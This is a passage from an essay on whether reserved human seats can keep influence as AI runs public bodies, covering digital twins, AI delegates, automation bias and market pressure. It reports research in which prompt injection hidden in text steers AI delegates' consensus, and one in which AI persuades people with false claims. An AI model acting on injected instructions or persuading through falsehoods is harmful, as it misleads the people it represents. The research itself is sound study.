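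Parliament could also entrench the seats in a constitution. Sahoo proposes that institutions doing long-term work have constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. Entrenchment would protect the seats well against neglect, since a minister looking to save €1.1 million couldn't quietly close the board. It would protect them less well against a government that was prepared to ignore the constitution and had machines that would follow its orders. Constitutions survive partly because powerful people who distrust each other need rules for sharing power. Carvalho thinks citizens may have to rely on such rivalries, but he also fears that AI could unite the interests of a small elite, which could then dispense with elections. Entrenchment is therefore a fairly convincing protection, but much less so if the powerful unite.

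A third possibility is to spread small powers across many bodies. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, a method called sortition. He expects AI to make government more efficient but also to bend its aims towards the interests of a narrow elite. People chosen at random would share the interests of ordinary citizens, and any lack of expertise would matter less if machines supplied it. A government that wanted to silence a hundred such panels would have to deal with each one, and some members would complain in public.

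Having many panels helps most with noticing that something is wrong. If each of 50 panels had a 5% chance of spotting a serious abuse in a given year, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would spot it is 92%. If they all relied on the same AI to summarise their files, they might all miss the same things, and the chance could be little better than 5%. Panel members who raise the alarm about an abuse still need someone with leverage to stop it, so the panels will do the most good while workers can still strike and the government still needs their taxes.

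## Whether people or machines should report what people want

The claimants' panel, which only reports to the agency's board, may seem the safest place for humans to sit, because claimants ought to know their own wishes better than anyone else. Aybars Tuncdogan and Oguz Acar, who teach marketing at King's College London, make a similar claim about all work in *AI Promises Humanity One Last Job. Helping AI Help Humanity*, published in Scientific American. They expect AI to take over every job eventually, and the last to go to be "human feedback provider", someone who tells AI systems what people want and when. They imagine AI working out how much salt to put in each morsel of food, and people taking part in experiments so that it can learn their tastes.

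They think even that job would end once a computer understood people completely. The job also carries no authority, because someone who gives feedback only supplies data, like a customer who fills in a survey, and whoever runs the AI decides what to do with it.

Others think machines could take over the reporting much sooner, and do it better than politicians. In 2018 the physicist César Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen an AI delegate. It would learn from her answers and any data she chose to share, then negotiate over legislation with other citizens' delegates. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* describes this plan, known as augmented democracy, as a way to reduce or even replace the role of human politicians. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes a very similar system, in which each owner decides how much freedom to give her delegate.

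In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) suggests that AI agents could first attend local government meetings on behalf of the many people who are affected but have no time to go. They could later take part in state and federal lawmaking. Caputo thinks the agents would help even if they only told people which proposals affected them, but he doubts that people would want AI to replace their participation entirely.

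The case for AI delegates is that a vote conveys little of what a person wants. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier point out in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) that citizens send their representatives a few coarse signals and leave them to guess the rest. A delegate could vote on hundreds of measures and consult its owner when it was unsure. If every claimant had one, the agency's board could put fifty questions to 100,000 people in a morning. The reliability of the answers would depend on how well a machine can predict what a person would say.

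### How a digital twin predicts an answer

A digital twin is a model of one person's views, used to predict how that person would answer or vote. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested twins of Americans who had spent an average of nearly two and a half hours answering over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic choices. To make each twin, the researchers put all of one person's answers into a language model's prompt. They then asked the model to answer a new question as that person would, and compared its answer with the person's own.

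Gudiño-Rosero built the Brazilian twins differently. The 267 volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies. Gudiño-Rosero described each volunteer by age, sex, education, location and political leaning, and retrained part of a language model on the choices of half of them. Each pair was included twice, once in each order, because the order of the options can affect a model's answer. The model then predicted the other half's choices from their descriptions. The best of six models was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But its training included no choices by the people it was tested on, so it was predicting how someone of that description would choose. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, concluded that such models were not ready for a full system of this kind.

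If people answer on a scale, researchers usually score a twin by how far it misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ length of the scale

If a claimant rates the agency's letters 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin predicts 6, the prediction is off by 1 point out of a possible 6, so its accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This measure makes poor predictions look good. In Peng and colleagues' studies, random answers scored 0.629.

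Some researchers also divide the score by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that in the first tests of twins built from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset Peng and colleagues used, the twins scored about 0.72 before this adjustment and 0.88 after it. This implies that people matched their own earlier answers at about 0.82. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews, reported a similar adjusted score of 85%. The adjustment is fair if people's answers vary at random, but it also treats real changes of mind as noise.

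### How much the personal detail adds

Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes, and checked whether twins beat cruder predictions.

| What the model was given | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

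Hours of questions made the twins only 0.002 more accurate than a short list of facts such as age, income and party did, and the difference could easily be chance. The questions did more to improve correlation, which measures whether the twins' predictions put people in the right order. If two claimants rate their trust in the agency at 2 and 4, and their twins predict 3 and 5, both predictions are wrong but the order is right. The correlation was still weak, at about 0.2, and it was lower on political questions.

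Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than the older GPT-4.1 they had started with. This suggests that the trouble isn't just a lack of general ability, though more capable models have come out since and may do better.

The twins also estimated averages poorly. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten people. On this evidence, the board could estimate the average claimant's view about as accurately by asking ten claimants picked at random as by using twins of all 100,000. It could also improve the estimate by asking more claimants, whereas adding twins wouldn't remove an error that they share.

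### Whose views the twins get wrong

Shared errors can reverse a result. Suppose 55% of claimants want a human appeals panel and the twins are right about 88% of claimants. If the twins are equally likely to be wrong about claimants who want the panel and those who don't, they will report about 54% support, and the board will still learn what the majority wants. If every mistake is about someone who wants the panel, they will report 43%.

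Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, found large errors of this kind despite good overall scores. They gave two language models short profiles of 5,141 Americans who had voted in the 2020 presidential election. Both models predicted about 85% of the votes correctly and came within about three percentage points of the Democrats' overall share. But both put the Democratic share among Native Americans nearly 14 points too high, though that estimate is imprecise because the data included only 89 Native Americans. The errors for men are better established. In three elections, one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, put men's support for the Democrats 8.5 to 10.6 points too low and made the gap between men and women about three times as wide as it was.

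The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Qi and colleagues ran each prediction five times, but Claude gave the same vote every time for over 99% of people, including most of those it got wrong. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a prediction is right, which weakens the idea that a delegate will consult its owner when it is unsure. When the researchers told Claude not to under-represent people's racial communities, the error for Native Americans doubled to almost 26 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race made it underestimate Black voters' support for the Democrats by 18.5 points. The researchers could tell which changes helped only because they had a record of how people said they had voted. An agency that used twins would similarly have to keep asking claimants what they think to check the twins' accuracy.

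The people the agency most needs to hear from may be the hardest to predict. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education. In Brazil, the models did worse for people without a degree, and for conservatives and centrists. Peng and colleagues' twins also accepted algorithms in hiring more readily than the real people did. A board that asked twins whether claimants minded having an AI decide their cases might therefore underestimate the claimants' objections.

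Twins may be least reliable on new questions, which are the ones the board would most want to ask. Peng and colleagues' twins were strongly influenced by which option was the default in a well-known experiment, but not in a newly designed experiment on the same effect. The researchers suspect that the model had learned the well-known result from its training data. If so, a twin could do well on old survey questions and still be a poor guide to opinion on a benefit rule that nobody has debated yet.

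### How well politicians know their voters

Human representatives often misjudge what the public wants, so machines have a low standard to beat. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 American politicians to estimate what their constituents thought on nine issues. Politicians in both parties overestimated support for conservative policies, often by more than ten percentage points, and Republicans overestimated it more than Democrats. One likely reason is that conservative citizens had been contacting them more. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues later interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found the same conservative bias in most of them. In the same four countries, Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating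 public opinion, and often got the majority view wrong.

Voters' own choices also reflect their views imprecisely. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini recommended a party to 6,022 people from a German election survey. For just over half of them, the recommended party matched their views on tax and spending, immigration and climate change better than the party they chose. They might have had other good reasons for their choice, and people asking a chatbot for advice would rarely set out their views and priorities as neatly as the researchers did.

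These studies don't show that twins report opinion better than politicians do, because they tested the two on different tasks. Predicting a presidential vote from someone's ideology is much easier than estimating support for a particular policy. The comparison with ordinary opinion polls is more important. A random sample of 1,000 people usually comes within about three points of the truth, so politicians who want to know what voters think already have a better source than their own impressions. Twins have an advantage only where polling is impractical, such as on every clause of a long bill.

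Better information also does little good if representatives ignore it. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 American legislators a dashboard showing their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about those opinions afterwards. The agency's board might also ignore a report from 100,000 twins. A claimant who sat in the room and asked why nothing had changed would be harder to ignore.

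### What a prediction leaves out

Augmented democracy assumes that people already have preferences for a delegate to report. Sanders and Schneier are broadly hopeful about delegates, but this assumption is their most basic worry, because they say people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate. Someone who leaves the arguing to her delegate may never form a view, and may then accept the delegate's view as her own.

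Discussion can change people's views a lot. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss policy and question experts. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the country fell from 79% to 40%. Twins that perfectly captured these voters' views on Thursday would have been badly wrong by Sunday. But most citizens never take part in such discussions, so a twin might predict their votes quite well. Whether that counts as representing them depends on whether a representative should report what people think now or what they would think after a proper discussion.

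AI delegates could hold the discussion themselves. On *Habermolt* (2026), a public platform, AI agents learn their users' views and argue for them in online discussions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), each user can review her agent's contributions and change them at any time. This answers part of the objection, because a user who reads the exchange may meet an argument she hadn't considered. If she doesn't read it, her agent may reach a compromise she has no reason to accept, since nobody has persuaded her.

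Bargaining raises a similar difficulty. The preferences of the agency's three board members, Ann, Ben and Cara, form a cycle, and delegates that reported them perfectly would only reproduce it. To break the cycle, somebody has to make an offer, such as faster decisions this year and higher payments next year. Ann may not know whether she would accept until she hears it, and her answer may depend on whether she trusts Cara to keep her word. Her delegate can guess, but then it is deciding for her as well as reporting what she wants.

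Delegates that argue in words are also open to manipulation. Gudiño-Rosero used data from a 2023 British deliberation to study prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to a model in ordinary text. These attacks can amplify some opinions, suppress others, or redirect the consensus a model draws up. The thesis also tests defences, including training the model to resist. People fall for tricks too, but they don't all fall for the same one. If 100,000 delegates ran on the same model, a trick that worked on one of them might work on all of them.

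Lechterman has a different objection to AI politicians, chatbots that themselves run for office, such as Alisa, which was put forward as a challenger to Vladimir Putin in 2018. Politicians also negotiate compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet people with problems, and he thinks a chatbot couldn't do all this without human supervision. He allows that a more advanced AI agent might, so this objection may not last. His criticism of Hidalgo doesn't depend on AI's present limits. He argues that politicians are supposed to exercise judgement, that some develop expertise most voters lack, and that a parliament of perfectly faithful delegates would reproduce their owners' mistakes and prejudices. Lavi accepts that populism is a danger and would protect basic principles in a constitution, as democracies already do.

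At the agency, the clearest gap between the panel and the twins is in experience. If the helpline starts cutting people off after forty minutes, the claimants on the panel will know because it happened to them. A twin has only the answers its owner gave before the problem began, and it can respond only to questions that somebody thinks to ask.

### Whether a delegate gives its owner any influence

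Jan Kulveit, who led the work on *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that people could still lose influence even if developers solved all these problems and everyone had a faithful delegate. Companies and states would also use AI systems to pursue their goals. They could afford better ones, so a citizen's cheap model would face a company's best model running at full power.

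Kulveit answers the objection that big companies already have better lawyers than their opponents by arguing that AI would make the imbalance worse. Companies now rely on human thinking, so a clever individual can sometimes outwit them. They also lose information and waste effort because their work is spread across many people, whereas a company's AI systems could share everything and act together. Citizens' delegates would find it harder to act together because each would pursue a different person's goals.

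A claimant whose delegate argues with the agency's AI would be in this position. Her delegate might find a mistake in her file, which would help her a lot. But the agency writes the rules, owns the system that judges the argument, and may hold more data about people like her than her delegate does.

One commenter on Kulveit's essay suggests that the government could give every citizen an equally powerful delegate and have the delegates debate in a controlled setting, like a giant parliament. Another thinks that delegates with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators, which would reduce the companies' advantage. These are good replies to the problem of unequal machines, but they rely on a government that wants citizens to have power. Kulveit concludes that people need a state committed to empowering them, and that delegates would help only marginally. Lavi calls power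 the most pressing worry, because leaders would have to set the system up and then step aside, but still thinks a small chance of success is worth pursuing.

A delegate needs a detailed record of its owner's political opinions to vote well for her, and that record could also expose what a secret ballot is designed to hide. Lavi replies that armies and banks protect their data, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. This reply is less convincing for people who depend on the state, because a claimant may reasonably not want a government agency to run a model of what she thinks of the government.

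### Japan's Team Mirai

Team Mirai, a Japanese party founded in 2025 by the AI engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno, has tried combining machine reporting with human representation. A citizen describes a problem to the party's chatbot, which asks follow-up questions and drafts a proposal. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches her experience. If enough people support the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's human legislators may submit to parliament.

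Team Mirai won one seat in Japan's upper house in July 2025. On 8 February 2026 it won eleven seats in the lower house, all by proportional representation (The Japan News, *Japan's Team Mirai Secures 11 Seats in Its 1st Lower House Election*, 2026). *Gli informatici entrano in politica* (Internazionale, 2026) reports that it received 3.8 million votes, or 6.7%, and became the sixth-largest party in that house. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 policy suggestions for its manifesto, and that people have spent about 8,000 hours with its AI interviewer.

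Here the AI helps people put their views into words, and they check the result before anyone relies on it. This avoids the worst problem with twins, that they speak for people who may never learn what was said. But the party still doesn't get a neutral picture of public opinion, because people who volunteer to talk to a chatbot are unlikely to resemble the whole electorate. Sanders and Schneier also associate the party's support with young, urban voters.

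Its politicians have also kept using their own judgement. In the 2026 campaign, most parties promised to cut the consumption tax. Anno argued that a hasty cut could fuel inflation, and said afterwards that voters who agreed may have chosen his party because no other party was saying so. Like Burke in Bristol, he was asking people to support his view of what was good for the country.

By August 2026 many of the party's bills were small and uncontroversial, such as one to extend HPV vaccination to men. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the party takes no position on divisive issues, holds a direct vote on them and acts only if there is consensus. Its stand on the consumption tax, however, was not neutral. A party with eleven of the 465 seats in the lower house can wait for consensus, but a government, or the board of a benefits agency with a budget to divide, often has to choose while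 people still disagree.

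## How much influence a human representative would really have

People in reserved seats on the agency's board or appeals panel might not change what the agency does, although nearly every argument for reserving those seats depends on their doing so. A seat could carry too little power for it to matter who holds it, or its holder could simply follow a better-informed machine's advice. Economists have good evidence on how much a seat matters, from studies of village councils and company boards that did not involve AI. The evidence on machine advice comes mostly from short experiments, nearly all with participants who weren't representing anyone.

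### Women who lead Indian village councils

Since the mid-1990s, India has reserved the top post in a third of its village councils for women, choosing the councils at random. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, used this as an experiment. Because the choice was random, villages with and without a reservation should be alike on average in everything else. Villages that freely elect a woman may differ from others in many ways, so comparing them with the rest would be misleading.

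Chattopadhyay and Duflo's data covered 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan, which provide local public goods such as wells and roads. Leaders of each sex invested more in what their own sex needed. In an earlier version of the study, with 165 councils, women put more into water, fuel and roads, while men put more into education. Councils whose leadership was reserved for women built or repaired, on average, about nine more drinking-water facilities in West Bengal and between two and three more in Rajasthan.

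According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, women leaders were no more responsive to women's complaints than to men's. They served women better because they already wanted the same things as other women. This suggests that if the agency filled its board with retired lawyers and gave them excellent reports on what claimants want, they still might not make the decisions that claimants on the board would.

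The finding may not hold everywhere. Radu Ban and Vijayendra Rao studied village councils in four southern Indian states in 2008 and found no sign that women leaders made decisions more in line with women's wishes.

### Worker directors in Germany

A German stock corporation has a supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the managers and often has to approve large investments. Until 1994, nearly all of these companies had to give workers at least a third of the seats. A reform then exempted companies founded after 10 August 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees, but older companies had to keep their worker directors. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compared companies founded shortly before the cut-off with those founded shortly after it.

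Worker directors made little or no difference to pay. The estimated wage increases, from 0.4% to 2.3%, were too close to zero to count as an effect, and the main comparisons ruled out increases above 4%. American unions typically raise pay by 10 to 20%. Labour's share of the companies' income did not rise either.

The effects on other decisions look bigger. Jäger and colleagues found that companies with worker directors invested more, although some economists had predicted that owners would invest less if workers on the board could claim part of the returns. According to a summary of their study, these companies had 40 to 50% larger capital stocks in the long run. In the revised paper, they write more cautiously that worker directors increased investment "if anything". In an earlier version, they also found that these companies outsourced less work.

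Later studies have mostly found similar results. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) review a 1991 reform in Finland that gave workers a right to representation in companies with at least 150 employees. The reform raised wages slightly and productivity somewhat more. A study of large French companies, where relations between workers and managers are more hostile, found results similar to those in Germany and Finland. Across 14 European democracies, ten major reforms had no significant effect on wage growth or labour's share of income, though country-level estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

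### Why the two studies differ

Women leaders changed what Indian village councils built, while worker directors had little effect on wages at German companies. One reason is that the women led their councils, whereas worker directors nearly always hold a minority of the votes, so shareholders can overrule them. Another is that the researchers measured different things. A village council decides directly whether to dig a well, but a German supervisory board doesn't set wages, which depend largely on agreements between unions and employers' associations. Worker directors do seem to have had some effect on large investments and outsourcing, which the board does decide.

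Jäger and Schoefer add that many European workers already have an informal say in how their workplace runs, so a formal seat can achieve less. Because the agency's claimants have no such say, a seat might do more for them.

A claimant who chaired the agency's board and could steer its budget would be roughly like an Indian council leader. A claimant who was one of eleven members would be more like a worker director. Her vote would decide an issue only if the other ten split evenly. If those ten voted independently and each was equally likely to vote either way, that would happen about 25% of the time. If each instead voted with the AI's recommendation four times out of five, it would happen less than 3% of the time. She could still persuade other members, and many German supervisory boards reportedly decide unanimously. Her influence would then depend on how readily her colleagues depart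 from the AI's advice.

### Advice that is usually right

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when there are signs that it is wrong. An official might stop a man's payments because the AI recommends it, even though his file shows that he was in hospital when he missed his appointment. She might also overlook a missing medical report because the AI did not flag it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

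*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the usual starting point on how well people work with AI, reviews 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares the performance of people working with AI to that of people alone and AI alone. It measures the differences by Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. A g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

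| Humans with AI, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

People did much better with AI's help, but when the AI was better than they were, the two together did worse than the AI alone. In one experiment in the review, AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. In another, AI classified pictures of birds with 73% accuracy, people with 81%, and the two together with 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

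The people judging hotel reviews did influence the results, but on balance their changes to the AI's answers made them worse. A similar thing could happen at the agency. Suppose officials review 1,000 of the AI's decisions, of which 30 are wrong. They correct 20 of these but also overturn 5% of the 970 correct decisions, which adds about 49 new mistakes. The total rises from 30 to 59. Now suppose the same officials hear only appeals, and 250 of 1,000 appealed decisions are wrong because claimants tend to contest the bad ones. If the officials again correct two thirds of the mistakes and overturn 5% of the correct decisions, the total falls from 250 to about 121. Their judgment is no better in the second case, but they are reviewing decisions that the AI is more likely to have got wrong.

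The review is a limited guide to representative roles. Its experiments mostly used older AI, on tasks with a measurable result, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the machine's answer. Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. They showed a small gain that could easily have been due to chance.

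### Cognitive surrender

More recent experiments examine how people think when an AI offers an answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on others.

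In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with it got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times out of five. Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave use the term cognitive surrender for cases where people stop reasoning and may come to believe that the machine's reasoning is their own. They distinguish it from automation bias, which concerns particular errors. Cognitive surrender would be a problem for anyone who wants an answerable judge, because a panel member could sincerely defend a decision at a hearing without ever having weighed the case herself.

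The researchers then tried to make people more careful by paying some participants for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither payment nor feedback. But they still got only 45.5% of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, less than the 64.2% they got right without it.

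Solving a puzzle in a laboratory differs from deciding a benefits appeal, and a chatbot that is wrong half the time is far less reliable than the agency's AI, which makes mistakes in 3% of cases. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be sensible. A panel member who always agreed with the agency's AI would usually be right, but she would have no influence and would get little practice at noticing when she should disagree.

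A human representative's influence may shrink over time and as machines improve. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbots that gave people only instructions, only answers, or both. In a later article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Spatola reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers. When the system later made mistakes, those people were worse at spotting even obvious ones. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI help. Dell'Acqua had predicted that people would make less effort when the AI was better, and the recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with a worse one.

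AI may also discourage panel members from admitting that they are unsure and asking for more evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people are less willing to say this even when the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate.

### An adviser that can argue

AI can change people's political opinions as well as their answers to puzzles, so it might also influence a board member on questions of value, such as whether to spend money on higher payments or faster decisions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had text conversations with an AI or another person who was trying to persuade them. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation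 that typically lasted 14 minutes.

The AI moved opinion 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. In a later experiment, debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points. The AI was also better at getting people to act. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers increased the average amount people gave to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

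The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

A board member who reads the agency AI's briefings has to deal with this much information every week. The AI in these experiments had instructions to persuade people, and the agency's AI might not. But the experimental AI was told to persuade by providing a lot of information, which any briefing does. The minister who wants to cut the benefits bill could also have the agency's AI prepare the case for demanding an extra document, and the board would then hear that case from its most persuasive adviser.

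The effects faded, which is somewhat reassuring. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers could contact again. But a board member who votes the same afternoon doesn't have months to recover, and she will be briefed again before the next vote. The Indian study makes this more worrying. The women leaders' influence came from wanting different things from the men, so an adviser that gradually changed what a representative wanted would remove the reason for choosing her.

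### Blame without control

A human who has little influence may still get the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses to absorb the force of a crash. She wrote in her 2019 paper, quoted by The Straits Times, that the human in a complex automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Discussion afterwards focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with so little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

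Suppose the agency had two officials approve all 100,000 decisions. If each worked 1,600 hours a year, they would have less than two minutes per file and could do little except sign. If the AI wrongly refused a man and he lost his home because of it, an inquiry would find an official's signature on the refusal. She would have to answer for a decision she had no real chance to change, while the managers who gave her two minutes might not have to answer at all.

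In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't reliably do the oversight they require. He thinks the policies can also do harm, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe and lets agencies and their suppliers escape responsibility for it. Green would require agencies to show, before they use an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that any human oversight works, and then to submit this evidence to the public for approval.

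Spatola cites the legal researchers Ruschemeier and Hondrich, who object to the law's sharp distinction between automated and human decisions. If officials nearly always follow the machine, a decision that the law counts as human can be automated in practice.

Green's argument is strongest against routine approval of everything a machine does. It is weaker against a human appeal, where the claimant has a reason to point out what went wrong and may bring evidence the AI never had. The argument shows that the public learns very little from a rule requiring a human reviewer unless someone has checked how often she disagrees with the machine and whether she is right when she does. It doesn't show that removing her would make anyone safer.

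### When a seat carries real influence

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced how often people rejected a chatbot's wrong answer and found the right one, from roughly 18% of the time to 6%. But people with no time limit still usually followed its wrong answers, so time seems necessary but not sufficient. Payment and immediate feedback raised the figure to 37%, though the agency could rarely offer such feedback, since it may take a year to discover that a decision was wrong.

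The evidence that a representative needs her own information is less direct. People added to the AI's accuracy where they were better than it at the task, as with the birds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points with people who already knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 with those who knew less. Neither result comes from a public body, but it is reasonable to infer that a claimant whose calls to the helpline keep cutting off is harder to mislead about the helpline than a board member who knows only what the AI has told him.

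The case for a power to refuse rests on the contrast between Indian council leaders and German worker directors, but those two groups differed in many other ways. Nobody has randomly given some boards a veto over a machine's proposals and denied it to others. Formal power may also matter less than the contrast suggests, because Finnish companies gained from arrangements in which workers mostly exchanged information with managers and had few decision-making rights. However, those managers depended on their workers' cooperation, while an AI that runs an agency doesn't depend on cooperation from claimants.

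The claim that people will have more influence if they set goals than if they decide single cases is also an inference. The Indian leaders did change their councils' priorities, and a board choosing between higher payments and faster decisions has no more accurate answer to defer to. But no experiment described here asked people to set an institution's goals with advice from a machine that knew more than they did. The board would still rely on the AI to predict each option's effects. If the AI reports that wider eligibility would delay every payment by three weeks, a member who can't check the figure may vote against wider eligibility even though she has wanted it for years.

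## Whether reserved roles can survive competition

A human representative with no power costs an institution little more than her salary. If she can ask for more evidence and refuse what the AI proposes, she also slows the institution down, and a rival without such a representative may take its work. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen to firms, because they think AI will come to make better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers. Companies that insist on strict human oversight could become uncompetitive, and people who resist the pressure to remove humans, they write, "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

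### Two companies with human seats

Suppose companies A and B both process claims for benefits agencies. Each reserves some board seats for people who can delay the AI's decisions, and each makes a profit of €10 million a year. A company that dropped its seats would save €2 million. If its rival kept them, its faster service would also win €3 million of the rival's profit. But the people in these seats help prevent scandals that put agencies off the whole industry, so whenever one company drops its seats, A and B each lose €3 million.

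| | B keeps its human seats | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its human seats | A €10m, B €10m | A €4m, B €12m |
| A drops them | A €12m, B €4m | A €6m, B €6m |

If B keeps its seats, A makes €12 million by dropping its own and €10 million by keeping them. If B drops its seats, A makes €6 million by dropping its own and €4 million by keeping them. A therefore makes €2 million more by dropping its seats whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this prisoner's dilemma, both drop their seats and make €6 million each, although each would have made €10 million if both had kept them.

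More generally, let s be the saving from dropping the seats, b the profit won from a rival that keeps them, and h the harm that one company's choice does to each of the two. Dropping always pays if

s + b > h,

and both companies are better off if both keep their seats when

2h > s.

With these figures, the dilemma arises if h is between €1 million and €5 million. If h is lower, the companies do better without the seats, and if it is higher, each company will keep them out of self-interest. More competitors make the problem worse, because a company with one equal rival bears half the harm it causes the industry, while a company with nine bears only a tenth.

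The most doubtful figure is b. German companies with worker directors have competed with foreign firms for decades and invested at least as much as similar companies without such directors, so reserving a board seat for a human need not be a serious handicap today. But those directors sit in companies where everyone else also works at human speed. If an AI can renegotiate a contract in seconds, waiting for next month's board meeting becomes a much greater disadvantage.

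Kulveit and colleagues describe two further pressures. Employers pay payroll taxes on people and must meet minimum wage and safety rules, while AI systems bring few equivalent costs, so s is larger than the difference in performance alone would make it. People also have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, so a company that still wanted capable humans in its reserved roles might eventually struggle to find any.

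The companies could themselves try to protect the seats. If they expect to compete for many years, each can threaten to drop its seats as soon as the other does. A company that dropped its seats first would then make €12 million for one year and €6 million a year afterwards, instead of €10 million every year. It would be worse off if it values a euro of next year's profit at more than a third of a euro today. But the threat works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and a rival could keep its human directors while quietly taking away their work.

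A law that binds both companies is more reliable. Each gains €2 million a year by dropping its seats, so an expected fine above that amount would keep them both at €10 million. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine has to be more than €20 million. If B operates from a country where the law doesn't apply, it can drop its seats while A has to keep them, which would leave A with €4 million. A reservation for firms therefore needs to cover every company that sells in the same market, wherever it is based.

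### Courts, parliaments and armies

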